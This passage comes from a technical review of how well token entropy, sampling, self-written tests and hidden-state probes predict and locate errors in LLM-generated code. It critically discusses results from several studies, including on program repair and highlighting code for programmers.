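Researchers often also report the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. The Brier score therefore also improves when the confidence better separates correct programs from incorrect ones.

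A score can do well on one of these properties and fail on the other. If half of a model's programs work, and a score gives 0.99 to every working program and 0.98 to every broken one, its AUROC is a perfect 1 but its ECE is about 0.49. Anyone who reads 0.98 as the probability that a program works will be badly misled. A score that gives 0.5 to every program would be perfectly calibrated, because half of them work, but it couldn't help anyone choose between them.

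An entropy, such as 1.5 nats, must be converted to a probability before its calibration can be measured. The common method is Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to programs whose correctness is already known. The fitted curve normally only rises or only falls, so it changes the scores but not the ranking of the programs by confidence. Rescaling can therefore correct calibration, but it doesn't change AUROC.

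### How well entropy ranks programs

*Code Is More Than Text*, published in June 2026, tested five open models of roughly 14 to 32 billion parameters on four Python benchmarks: 164 problems from HumanEval, 500 short tasks from MBPP, and 1,000 problems each from the introductory and interview levels of APPS, a collection of competition problems. Each model wrote one program per problem with greedy decoding, and a program counted as correct if it passed every hidden test. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four benchmarks. The multi-sample column shows the best result among three multi-sample baselines for each model.

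| Model | Mean entropy | Top-5 entropy | Best multi-sample baseline | Self-written tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.657 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.623 | 0.688 | 0.692 | 0.738 |
| Devstral-Small | 0.547 | 0.673 | 0.669 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.504 | 0.599 | 0.700 | 0.745 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.483 | 0.588 | 0.689 | 0.751 |

Top-5 entropy beats mean entropy on every benchmark for every model, which is good evidence that dilution is a problem. On Qwen3-14B, it also matches the best multi-sample baseline, which generates ten programs and compares them. Top-5 entropy takes 2.29 seconds per HumanEval problem, while the baseline takes 7.10.

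Qwen3-14B is the most favourable case, though. On Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, top-5 entropy is about ten points behind the best multi-sample baseline. With the DeepSeek model on HumanEval it scores 0.466, which makes it no use for finding the failures. That score is below the chance level of 0.5, but within the margin of error, because only about 31 of the model's 164 programs failed.

Results also vary by benchmark. With Qwen3-14B, top-5 entropy reaches 0.813 on the introductory APPS problems but only 0.570 on MBPP. Most of the model's failures on MBPP seem to come from misunderstanding what the function should do. It normally solves 54 per cent of MBPP, but in a side experiment it solved 98 per cent of a 100-problem subset when given pseudo-code derived from the reference solution. A model that misunderstands the task can still assign high probability to every token it writes,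 which may explain why entropy does worse on MBPP.

Each problem contributes one program, so these AUROCs compare programs for different problems. A score can get a high AUROC by tracking how hard each problem is for the model. A high AUROC therefore does not establish that the score could identify the incorrect program among several attempts at the same problem, or locate the faulty line.

The paper also splits the tokens of Qwen3-14B's programs into code and comments. Top-5 entropy has an AUROC of 0.716 over the code alone and 0.375 over the comments alone. A value so far below 0.5 means that programs with more uncertain comments were more often correct. The paper says that uncertainty in comments goes with failure, but its own definition of the score implies the opposite. Oddly, including the comments helps slightly here, since the AUROC over all tokens is 0.728.

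The results are weaker outside Python. On Qwen3-Coder-30B's programs in C++, Java, Go and JavaScript, top-5 entropy had AUROCs of 0.625 to 0.690, and those for maximum entropy were slightly lower.

Results for larger closed models are similar. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three Gemini 2.5 models on 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL. They computed entropy over the few most probable tokens that the providers' interfaces return. The most uncertain token predicted failure better than the average over all tokens in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and language. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python, the AUROC was 0.770 for the most uncertain token and 0.582 for the average. Failure was harder to predict in SQL, where the AUROC for the most uncertain token ranged from 0.623 to 0.712. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that SQL's rigid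 syntax may keep token probabilities high whether or not the query is right.

### Comparing several programs

Generating several complete programs for the same prompt and comparing their results can separate uncertainty that affects the program's behaviour from harmless uncertainty, such as a choice of names. Token entropy can't separate the two. If the programs return different results for the same input, at most one of the behaviours is what the user wanted.

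Deciding when two programs agree is difficult. The multi-sample baseline that did best on Qwen3-14B uses CodeBLEU, which scores the overlap in wording, syntax and data flow, so a loop and a one-line `sum` look like disagreement even though they compute the same total.

In *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, Sharma and David (2025) sample five programs per problem and compare the behaviour of each pair with symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols that stand for any input and records the conditions under which it takes each path. Two programs go into different groups if the check finds an input on which they behave differently. Entropy over the groups is a form of semantic entropy that uses behaviour in place of meaning. Program equivalence is undecidable in general, so each check is limited to ten seconds, after which the method treats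 the two programs as equivalent.

The paper tests two old models, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and CodeGen-6B, on problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. On the easy problems, the correlation between the uncertainty of GPT-3.5's groups and the share of tests passed was −0.56. The probability of the top program had a correlation of only 0.17 with that share. For CodeGen, the figures were −0.24 and 0.02. The paper calls its correlations "strong" in one place and "weak" in another, which roughly fits the uncertainty results for GPT-3.5 and CodeGen respectively.

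One variant ignores the model's probabilities and gives each of the five programs equal weight. It did almost as well for GPT-3.5 (−0.51) and better for CodeGen (−0.31), so nearly all the useful information came from grouping the programs.

An example from the paper shows that weighting programs by their probabilities can hide uncertainty. The task is to count the passengers older than 60, given strings that contain a phone number, a gender, an age and a seat. CodeGen wrote three programs that each read the "age" from a different part of the phone number. All three are wrong, and each forms its own group. Their normalised weights are 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001, so the ordinary entropy over the groups is about 0.005 nats, which looks like near certainty. Equal weights give 1.10 nats, the maximum for three programs. Sharma and David get a high value, 7.4, from the unequal weights, but only because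 their formula adds the negative logarithms without multiplying each by its probability.

They also tested a rule that withholds a program when uncertainty is too high. It correctly classified 81.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's programs as good or bad. A rule based on the program's probability classified 36.5 per cent correctly, which is worse than random guessing. The paper gives the rate of bad programs accepted as 0.01 per cent, but even one program out of its 831 problems would be 0.12 per cent. The 0.01 is probably a fraction, equal to 1 per cent.

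The method has performed less well on newer models. *Code Is More Than Text* tested symbolic grouping as a baseline and reported an average AUROC of 0.697 on Qwen3-14B, but between 0.53 and 0.63 on the other four models. The time limit may be partly responsible, because any difference the checker misses counts as agreement.

Bouchard and colleagues replace the symbolic checker with a language model that judges whether two programs would give the same outputs for all valid inputs. They group one greedy program and ten samples by these judgments and compute entropy over the groups. On Python, this gave AUROCs of 0.829 to 0.859 for the five closed models, compared with 0.766 to 0.797 for the most uncertain token. On Java, the two methods performed almost equally well. The judge makes mistakes, but the choice of grouping method matters. A standard tool for comparing the meaning of English sentences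 put nearly all programs in one group, and the AUROC was then close to chance in almost every case.

### Running self-written tests

The third approach runs the program. The model writes ten test cases for the problem, each an input with an expected output, and the score is the share that its program passes. The hidden tests still determine whether the program is correct.

Running the program on tests that the model wrote can expose an error that the token probabilities don't reveal. A model may assign a probability near 1 to `range(1, n)` where the program needs `range(1, n + 1)`, yet write a test that correctly expects the numbers from 1 to 3 to sum to 6. The program fails this test because computing a small answer and writing a general procedure are separate tasks, and the model got only the first right. If the model misreads the problem, however, its tests are likely to contain the same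 mistake. For example, a model that treats "older than 60" as including people aged exactly 60 may write a wrong program and a wrong test that agree.

In *Code Is More Than Text*, self-written tests had the best average AUROC of any single method for all five models, between 0.738 and 0.764. They took 3.06 seconds per problem, only a third more than top-5 entropy. The tests require a safe place to run the code, with whatever files and libraries it needs.

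The paper then combines top-5 entropy and self-written tests with a further signal, the similarity of ten solution plans that the model writes in plain English. The combination averages 0.776 over the five models, compared with 0.752 for the tests alone. To see what each part contributes, the paper removes them one at a time for Qwen3-Coder-30B on MBPP:

| Signals used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.748 |
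| Without entropy | 0.746 |
| Without plans | 0.739 |
| Without tests | 0.617 |

Removing entropy lowers performance by 0.2 points, while removing the tests lowers it by 13.1. On MBPP, then, entropy adds almost nothing to the tests, even though the two are only weakly correlated (about 0.2). But MBPP is one of the benchmarks on which entropy does worst. On the introductory APPS problems, the same model's top-5 entropy has an AUROC of 0.807, higher than the tests (0.749) and slightly higher than the combination (0.796). The same ablation on APPS might well have given a different result.

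### Confidence in code revision

When a model fixes existing code, it copies most of its output from the input and is almost certain of those tokens. The few tokens it changes are the ones that matter, so averages should be diluted even more. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 14 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks were 777 bug fixes and 1,041 security fixes in JavaScript and TypeScript, and 900 changes requested by code reviewers in nine languages.

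They compared two averages with the minimum token probability and the mean of the $K$ lowest probabilities. An algorithm picks $K$ for each program by finding where the sorted probabilities level off. They applied Platt scaling to every score because raw token probabilities are seldom calibrated and post-training often makes their calibration worse.

After scaling, the averages often looked well calibrated but were almost useless. For CodeLlama-70B's bug fixes, the ECE was 0.03 with the length-normalised likelihood and 0.04 with the minimum. But the likelihood's confidences fell in only two of the ten bins, while the minimum's fell in eight. The Brier score was 0.24 for the likelihood and 0.20 for the minimum. CodeLlama-70B matched the reference fix 40.5 per cent of the time, so giving every fix a confidence of 0.405 would also result in a Brier score of 0.24. Across all 14 models, the averages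 filled one to three bins on this task and the minimum filled five to nine.

How well token probabilities predict correctness depends on what counts as correct. The bug fixes above had to match the reference text exactly, apart from whitespace. That standard favours token probabilities, because when probability is split between equally good names, a match is also less likely. For the security fixes, Lin and colleagues also used a static analyser, a tool that checks code without running it, and counted a fix as correct if it removed the warning and raised no new one. By that standard, minimum token probability was at most weakly related to correctness, with rank correlations from 0.00 to 0.18.

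For the code-review changes, the averages were slightly better than the minimum at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that a reviewer's comment usually allows several good edits, so one improbable token is weaker evidence of a mistake. Calibration was also poor on this task, and even with the minimum, CodeLlama-70B had an ECE of 0.21. This may be partly because the scaling curve was learned from a different collection of reviews.

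Their remedy is local rescaling, in which they group examples with similar content and raw confidence, then fit a separate curve to each group rather than one curve for the whole task. They report that this improved calibration most for code review and less for bug and security fixes. They chose the group settings by how well they did on the calibration measures, so the reported improvements may be overstated.

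### Confident errors

Token probabilities can be high throughout a program that is wrong. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) reports an extreme case. Three models each generated 20 programs per task at each of six temperatures, for 100 Python tasks designed to invite a security flaw. A program counted as secure if it passed its functional tests and resisted an attack. For the two models with available token probabilities, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, confidence based on those probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.80.

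At temperature 0, only 16.5 per cent of Gemini's programs were secure, yet the average confidence was about 0.97. All of the other 83.5 per cent had a confidence of at least 0.8. Many of these programs failed because they didn't work, not because they had a security hole, but that didn't lower the confidence. An average of 0.97 per token is normal for code, since most tokens are easy to predict, and it doesn't measure the probability that a program is safe.

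Another method in the study runs the tests on all 20 programs for a task and uses the share that passed as the confidence for each program. Its ECE is almost 0 because this confidence is calibrated by construction. It isn't really a prediction, since it requires running the tests whose results it is meant to predict, and it can't distinguish a good program from a bad one written for the same task.

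Siddiq and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were that their code was secure. The ECE of these answers averaged between 0.25 and 0.46. On a second benchmark, made up of fixes to real repositories, it rose to about 0.7 for all three models, partly because some patches did not build.

In a typical confident error, a prompt asks for a function that restores a user's session from data in a browser cookie, and the model writes `return pickle.loads(data)`. The `pickle` module is Python's built-in way of saving objects, and much published code uses it like this, so the model may give each of these tokens a probability near 1. But an attacker can craft a cookie that makes `pickle` run any code they choose. The entropy is low, and ten sampled programs may well all use `pickle`, so comparing them would not expose the flaw. If the model writes a test that saves a session and loads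 it again, the test will pass too.

Asking the model for another attempt may not help either. Siddiq and colleagues gave flagged programs back to the models and told them to fix the vulnerabilities while preserving functionality. None of the three models succeeded when the fix required replacing an unsafe function such as `pickle.loads`. They generally kept the function and added validation around it. When the prompt explicitly allowed them to replace it, GPT-4o-mini produced a secure and working program 4.6 per cent of the time, and the other two still never did.

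Confident errors also limit how good any uncertainty score can be. Suppose that a share $c$ of the wrong programs have the same scores as correct ones, and that every other wrong program ranks below all the correct ones. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = (1 - c) \times 1 + c \times 0.5 = 1 - \frac{c}{2}$$

Top-5 entropy on Qwen3-14B has an AUROC of 0.728, which gives $c \approx 0.54$. Real scores don't divide this neatly, because many correct programs also have high entropy. Still, a score can have a respectable AUROC even if it can't distinguish more than half of the failures from correct programs.

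## Can token probabilities show a programmer which part is wrong?

A programmer who learns that a function is probably wrong still has to find the mistake. The average token probability of a whole program doesn't show where the mistake is, and it barely differs between working and failing programs. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), correct solutions to HumanEval+ problems had a higher average than incorrect ones, but only by 0.007 to 0.012, depending on the model. On BigCodeBench, the average was higher for incorrect solutions with some models.

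The wrong tokens in a failing program might still have lower probabilities than the rest. To test this, researchers need failing programs in which they already know which tokens are wrong.

### Labelling the wrong tokens

In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) built such a collection from 1,775 programming problems. The problems include short Python functions from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, contest tasks from LiveCodeBench, and functions in popular GitHub projects from RepoCod. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B each wrote one program per problem at temperature 0. GPT-4o solved 46 per cent and Qwen 34 per cent.

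Gros and Devanbu then gave each failing program to two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, with instructions to repair it while changing as little as possible. These models were given information the original model did not have, including the failing tests and the reference solution where one existed. Of the repairs that passed every test, Gros and Devanbu kept the one that changed or inserted the fewest lines. If no repair passed, they used the reference solution, and if there was none, they discarded the program. This gave them a corrected version of 61 per cent of the failing programs.

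Comparing the original program with its repaired version shows which tokens were kept and which were edited. In the paper's example, GPT-4o wrote `>=` where the task required "greater than", and the repair changes only that token. A line counts as kept only if all its tokens are kept. If a program passed its tests, all its tokens count as kept.

Missing code needs a special rule because there is no token to label. If the repair inserts code, the token just after the insertion counts as edited. For example, if a function lacks a check for an empty list, the label falls on the first token of the statement after the missing check, which may be correct.

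These labels pick out a mistake less precisely when the repair is large. The model-written repairs of GPT-4o's HumanEval+ programs changed 7.5 tokens on average, or 16 per cent of the program. On LiveCodeBench they changed 97 tokens, or 46 per cent. A repair that replaces nearly half of a program suggests that the approach was wrong, and there may be no single faulty part to find. On RepoCod, more than half of the corrected versions are reference solutions, which differ from GPT-4o's code in 64 per cent of the tokens, and some of those differences must be stylistic.

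### The Brier skill score

The task is to forecast, for every token or line, the probability that the repair keeps it. The Brier score introduced earlier, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, is hard to interpret here because most tokens are kept. Someone who forecasts a high probability everywhere gets a low error without knowing anything about the code. The Brier skill score corrects for this by comparing the forecaster with one who always gives the overall share of kept tokens. With forecasts $p_i$, outcomes $o_i$ (1 for kept, 0 for edited) and the overall share $\bar{o}$,

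$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2, \qquad B_{\text{ref}} = \bar{o}\,(1-\bar{o}), \qquad \text{BSS} = \frac{B_{\text{ref}} - B}{B_{\text{ref}}}$$

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who knows only the overall share has a skill of 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. Gros and Devanbu cite a convention from weather forecasting that treats a skill above 0.05 as useful.

Suppose the repairs keep 90 per cent of all tokens, and a forecaster gives 0.6 to every kept token and 0.3 to every edited one. The ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1. But the forecasts for the kept tokens are far too low:

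$$B = 0.9 \times 0.4^2 + 0.1 \times 0.3^2 = 0.153, \qquad B_{\text{ref}} = 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$$

$$\text{BSS} = \frac{0.09 - 0.153}{0.09} = -0.70$$

Platt scaling could easily fix this forecaster by fitting a curve that turns 0.6 into nearly 1 and 0.3 into nearly 0, which would raise the skill to almost 1. A signal with a bad raw score may therefore still be useful, but if the skill stays near zero after rescaling, the signal contains little information.

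### Raw probabilities have almost no skill

Gros and Devanbu compared token probability with several other forecasting methods. For each line, they used the lowest token probability. The table gives the results for lines, averaged over five rounds. In each round, they fitted the rescaling and any classifier on one part of the data and tested on the rest.

| Method | GPT-4o: raw skill | Rescaled | AUROC | Qwen: raw skill | Rescaled | AUROC |
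|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.61 | −1.18 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Five further samples | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Asking the model | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.75 | −0.72 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Probe, 0.5B model | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Probe, 7B model | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.83 |

Token probability ranks last in every column, and rescaling barely improves it. For single tokens, the rescaled skill is 0.02 for GPT-4o and 0.00 for Qwen.

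The raw scores are so low because the probabilities are high nearly everywhere. According to the paper's counts, the repairs edited about 39 per cent of Qwen's tokens. Giving every token a probability of 1 would therefore produce a skill of −0.64, close to the −0.62 for Qwen's token probabilities. The paper doesn't specify whether it recorded these probabilities before or after applying the temperature setting. This matters at temperature 0, where applying the setting gives every chosen token a probability of 1. But the recorded probabilities can't all have been 1, because the AUROC for lines would then have been exactly 0.50.

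Rescaling lowers the expected calibration error of the token probabilities to 0.01 for both models, but the rescaled probabilities have almost no skill. Gros and Devanbu call the cause of this low error "bucket collapse". When a signal is nearly unrelated to the outcome, the best-fitting curve is almost flat, so every token gets a forecast close to the overall share. Such forecasts are well calibrated in the same way as a score of 0.5 for every program when half of them work, but a display based on them would give every line nearly the same shade.

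This seems to contradict the study of drift points, where the median entropy was 1.26 nats at the token where the code first went wrong and 0.03 elsewhere. But the two studies count different tokens. A drift point is a single token, while a repair may edit dozens, most of which follow from an earlier choice. Once a model has begun the wrong kind of loop, it can write the body with high confidence, and the repair replaces the body too. So the model may be uncertain at the start of an error but confident about most of its tokens. This would explain why GPT-4o's AUROC is highest on HumanEval+ (0.70 for lines), where the repairs are small. It would not explain Qwen's AUROC of 0.54 there, since Qwen's repairs are just as small.

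### Better forecasts from other sources

The methods that did better all use more than the probability of each written token. In one, Gros and Devanbu generated five more programs at temperature 0.8 and counted how many retained each token of the original, so a token retained in three of the five scores 0.6. This uses the same model as token probability, but it continues the alternatives into whole programs. If different early choices lead to different loop bodies in the new programs, the whole original body gets a low score, even if the model wrote each of its tokens with near certainty. In another method, they asked each model to reason about its own program and then give its confidence in every line.

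A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states, the vectors that a network keeps for each position in the text. Here, the probe takes each token's vector from a middle layer, compresses it to 32 numbers and, for each of the 32, keeps the largest value among the tokens of a line. A logistic regression turns these 32 values into a probability that the repair keeps the line. Unlike token probability, the probe learns from labelled examples. The data consist of 1,368 programs by GPT-4o, 546 with labelled errors, and 1,355 by Qwen, 747 with labelled errors.

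GPT-4o's hidden states are not public, so the probes read the hidden states of a Qwen model that was given GPT-4o's finished code. Their success shows that a second model's hidden states contain clues about what a repair will change, but it is not evidence about GPT-4o's uncertainty. For Qwen's programs, the 7B probe reads the states of the model that wrote the code, but its skill is 0.33, compared with 0.31 for a probe on a model with a fourteenth of the parameters. Most of the information the probes use therefore seems to be available to any reader of the code.

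#### Finding bad programs or bad lines

A skill of 0.2 or 0.3 is also weaker evidence than it seems that a probe can locate errors. The data mix working programs with failing ones, so a probe can raise its skill by detecting a bad program and lowering its forecast for every line in it.

The paper's counts for GPT-4o allow an estimate of the size of this effect. The repairs edited about 45,000 of 152,000 tokens, all of them in failing programs, which contain roughly 100,000 tokens. A forecaster who knew which programs failed, but not where, would give every token in a working program a probability of 1 of needing no edit, and every token in a failing program 0.55. That forecaster would have a token-level skill of about 0.2. The probes' skill was lower, at 0.14 and 0.17, so these scores alone can't establish that the probes located any errors, though they may well have located some.

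*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, the thesis on classifiers that read internal states, separates judging whole programs from locating faulty lines. Its probes judged whole programs well, with an AUROC of up to 0.90 on LiveCodeBench. Predicting faulty lines was much harder when correct and incorrect programs were mixed. When the program was already known to be wrong, the best probe ranked a faulty line among its three most suspicious lines 81 per cent of the time. How good that figure is depends on the length of the programs, because random guessing succeeds more often on short ones. In a ten-line function with one faulty line, three lines picked at random would include it 30 per cent of the time.

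#### Datasets the probe has not seen

Gros and Devanbu also trained probes on three of the datasets and tested them on the fourth. The table gives the probes' rescaled skill for lines, next to the results of using five further samples, a method that needs no training apart from the rescaling.

| Tested on | 7B probe, GPT-4o | 7B probe, Qwen | Five samples, GPT-4o | Five samples, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
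| HumanEval+ | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| MBPP+ | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| RepoCod | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The probes lose most of their skill. On RepoCod, the only dataset drawn from real projects, the skill of the probe for Qwen falls to 0.01. RepoCod is the worst case only for Qwen, although Gros and Devanbu describe it as the worst case in general. For GPT-4o's code, the smaller probe has a skill of 0.08 on RepoCod, which is still low but slightly higher than on any other dataset.

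Part of the drop comes from a change in the baseline used to measure skill. In the pooled results, a probe could gain skill by identifying which dataset a program came from, since the repairs edited about 2 per cent of GPT-4o's tokens on HumanEval+ and about half on RepoCod. Forecasts based only on the dataset would have a token-level skill of about 0.06. The separate results compare each forecast with the average for its own dataset, so identifying the dataset no longer helps.

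Methods that use further samples work best on RepoCod, where a programmer would need the help most. Asking the model works well on the short problems, with a rescaled skill of 0.36 for GPT-4o on HumanEval+, but fails on RepoCod, with a rescaled skill of 0.03. Raw token probability has a rescaled skill of at most 0.04 on every dataset.

### A weak pointer with tests behind it

Repair programs have made better use of the same signals. In *Enhancing Automated Program Repair via Faulty Token Localization and Quality-Aware Patch Refinement*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) present TokenRepair, which uses token uncertainty to decide where to change a failed patch. They tested it with five open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters on Java bugs: 154 from real projects in the Defects4J collection and 163 from HumanEval-Java.

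TokenRepair defines the uncertainty $U(n)$ at position $n$ as 1 minus the margin between the two most probable tokens. A token becomes a suspect if its uncertainty is higher than that of the token before it. Its score combines the level with the size of the jump, and shrinks with distance from the start of the patch:

$$S(n) = U(n)\,\log\frac{U(n)}{U(n-1)} \times \alpha^n$$

Before the last factor is applied, a token with an uncertainty of 0.9 scores 3.4 if its predecessor had 0.02, and 0.4 if its predecessor had 0.6. Tokens where the model suddenly becomes unsure therefore score higher than tokens within a long uncertain stretch. Kong and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which halves the score with every further token, so the same jump scores about a thousandth as much ten tokens later. The first token has no predecessor, so the method settles it by a vote among several generated patches.

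TokenRepair takes the three highest-scoring tokens. At each position, it tries several of the model's most probable alternatives and has the model complete the patch greedily from there. It then runs the tests on every candidate. If none passes, it gives the failures to the model, which generates new patches, up to a limit of about 50 patches per bug.

One Defects4J bug shows why this can work. The faulty line returns `fit(new Gaussian.Parametric(), guess)`, and the correct one returns `fit(guess)`. The token `new` had the highest score, and `guess` was among the alternatives at that position. Choosing `guess` removes the unwanted argument, because the model then rewrites everything after it. The score can therefore help without marking every wrong token, as long as it marks a place where an alternative leads to a better continuation.

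#### How accurate the pointer is

Kong and colleagues report a localisation accuracy of 0.589 to 0.695, averaged over lists of one to five suspect tokens. With their chosen setting, the top suspect was faulty in 41 to 48 per cent of cases on Defects4J and 23 to 34 per cent on HumanEval-Java, depending on the model. At least one of the top three suspects was faulty in 67 to 74 per cent of cases on Defects4J and 62 to 70 per cent on HumanEval-Java.

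These numbers are far better than one would expect from Gros and Devanbu's AUROCs, but TokenRepair's task is much easier. It is given the block of code that contains the bug, so it searches a short patch instead of a whole function. The paper also doesn't report how often a randomly chosen token would be faulty. That rate could be high, because a bad patch of ten tokens may contain several faulty ones.

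The table shows how many Defects4J bugs each method fixed correctly. ChatRepair, an earlier method, gives the model its test failures but does not pick out suspect tokens. "Random tokens" is TokenRepair with the suspect tokens picked at random.

| Model | ChatRepair | TokenRepair, random tokens | TokenRepair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 51 | 50 | 63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 46 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 45 | 44 | 53 |
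| CodeGemma-7B | 43 | 45 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B v1.5 | 39 | 43 | 54 |

When it chooses tokens at random, TokenRepair performs about as well as ChatRepair, so nearly all of its advantage depends on choosing them by uncertainty. The full method's figures are slightly inflated because they are the best of six settings tried on the same bugs. The gains were smaller on HumanEval-Java. The paper reports improvements of 3.3 to 16.1 per cent on that benchmark "across all models", but its table shows DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B fixing 98 bugs with TokenRepair and 99 with plain repeated sampling.

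The comparison with random tokens doesn't quite prove that uncertainty finds the errors. At a random position, the model usually has no serious alternative, so trying its second and third choices wastes attempts, whereas at a position with a small margin the second choice is almost as probable as the first. The method might therefore do better because it picks positions where a change is productive, whether or not the original token was the mistake. A stricter control would choose at random among the uncertain positions.

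#### Why tests make the difference

Suppose a patch has 20 tokens, one of which is wrong, and the three tokens the pointer flags include the wrong one 70 per cent of the time. If the alternatives tried include the right replacement in half of those cases, one round fixes the patch 35 per cent of the time. Three tokens chosen at random would include the wrong one 15 per cent of the time, so at the same replacement rate a round would succeed about 8 per cent of the time.

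In both cases, most of the candidates are useless, but the tests reject them in seconds, so false alarms do as little harm here as they do in AdaDec. A programmer given the same three suspected locations would have to check each one by reading, and in three cases out of ten all three would be correct.

A patch can pass every test and still be wrong. With Qwen, TokenRepair produced patches that passed every test for 80 Defects4J bugs, but when three researchers checked them by hand, only 63 were right. TokenRepair also can't be used where tests don't exist, which is where a programmer would most want a hint.

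### Highlighting code for programmers

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether highlights help people. The researchers gave 30 programmers at a large American technology company three flawed Python solutions to correct. They had generated the solutions in June 2022 with OpenAI's Codex, using easy problems from LeetCode, a site for interview practice. Each participant had up to ten minutes per task and could run unit tests at any time.

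Each participant did one task without highlights, one with the least probable tokens highlighted, and one with highlights on the tokens a programmer was most likely to edit. The order of the tasks and the condition assigned to each were random. The code was the same in all three conditions, and the two kinds of highlighting covered almost the same number of characters (205 and 203 over the three tasks), so any difference between their results comes from where the highlights were.

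The "edit model" behind the third condition was based on human edits, not a language model. Nine other people had solved the same tasks earlier, six to each task, starting from the same Codex solutions. A token was highlighted if at least four of the six had changed or deleted it. The highlights were therefore close to an answer key. No tool could produce them for new code, and Vasconcelos and colleagues present them as a best case.

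| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| The same tokens left unchanged without highlights | – | 76.8% | 53.5% |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

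Highlighting low-probability tokens gave no benefit on any measure. Participants were slightly slower and passed fewer tests with the highlights than without them, though neither difference was statistically significant.

Participants were significantly faster when likely edits were highlighted than when low-probability tokens were ($p = 0.003$). The advantage over no highlights was less certain ($p = 0.066$). Accuracy did not differ significantly, even though the highlights of likely edits were close to an answer key. The time limit probably hid part of the effect, since 70 per cent of participants ran out of time in each of the other two conditions, compared with 44 per cent with likely edits highlighted.

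People might edit a highlighted token because it needs editing anyway or because the highlight prompts them to. The last rows about unchanged tokens separate these two reasons. Without highlights, participants left 53.5 per cent of the likely edits unchanged, and highlighting them reduced this to 35.3 per cent. For low-probability tokens, highlighting made a difference of only three percentage points. People seem to have looked at these tokens, found nothing wrong, and moved on. One participant described the highlights as "noise, so I completely ignored it".

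#### What the probabilities picked out

The low-probability highlights fell on words that begin a statement, such as `if` and `return`, on comparison operators, and on new variable names. The studies of syntax and line position found uncertainty in much the same places, whether or not the program was correct.

The highlights also missed some glaring errors. For the task of recognising "ugly numbers", whose only prime factors are 2, 3 and 5, Codex wrote a function in recognisable Ruby, with `end` closing each block and `true` and `false` in lower case. None of this works in Python, yet the more obvious errors received no highlight. After a first line of Ruby, `end` is expected, so a high probability for it is correct as a prediction of the text.

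In a task about writing numbers in base 7, even the likely-edit highlight didn't mark everything that needed changing. Codex had added a superfluous `"0"` to every output, and the highlight marked only this character. Deleting it was enough to pass the unit tests, but the function then failed for an edge case that they didn't cover. Three of the nine participants with this highlight submitted that version, compared with three of ten who had low-probability highlights and two of eleven who had none. These groups are too small to show that the highlight caused the mistake. But participants with the likely-edit highlight submitted the incomplete version sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 for those with low-probability highlights and 7.5 for those with none.

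The missing case had no characters to highlight, which is a problem for every method that highlights code. The problem is worse if people trust unmarked code, and several participants said they took the absence of a highlight as a sign that the code was correct.

#### Highlighting by importance

A later tool, *HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025), changes what the highlight measures. It first used the entropy at each step of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. In pilot tests, this highlighted so much that users felt overwhelmed, because many uncertain steps concerned variable names or the wording of messages. It also missed low-entropy choices that a user ought to check, such as a popular library function that is unsafe for the purpose.

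At every step, HiLDe generates the rest of the line for each of the main alternative tokens. A second, smaller model compares each version with the original and rates how much the change would matter, for instance to security or efficiency. HiLDe adjusts the probabilities by this rating before it computes the entropy. An even choice between two variable names then gets a low score, but a token can be highlighted if an unlikely alternative would make the program safer. Clicking on a highlighted token shows the alternatives with a short explanation of each.

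In the study, 18 people, 16 of them students, wrote short Python and C programs prone to security flaws. Each used HiLDe for two tasks and an ordinary assistant, built on the same model, for the other two. The ordinary assistant could show up to five complete suggestions but no highlights or explanations. Participants' programs had an average of 2.67 vulnerabilities with HiLDe and 3.89 with the ordinary assistant ($p = 0.01$). Participants also took about twice as long to accept a suggestion with HiLDe, 76 seconds instead of 36.

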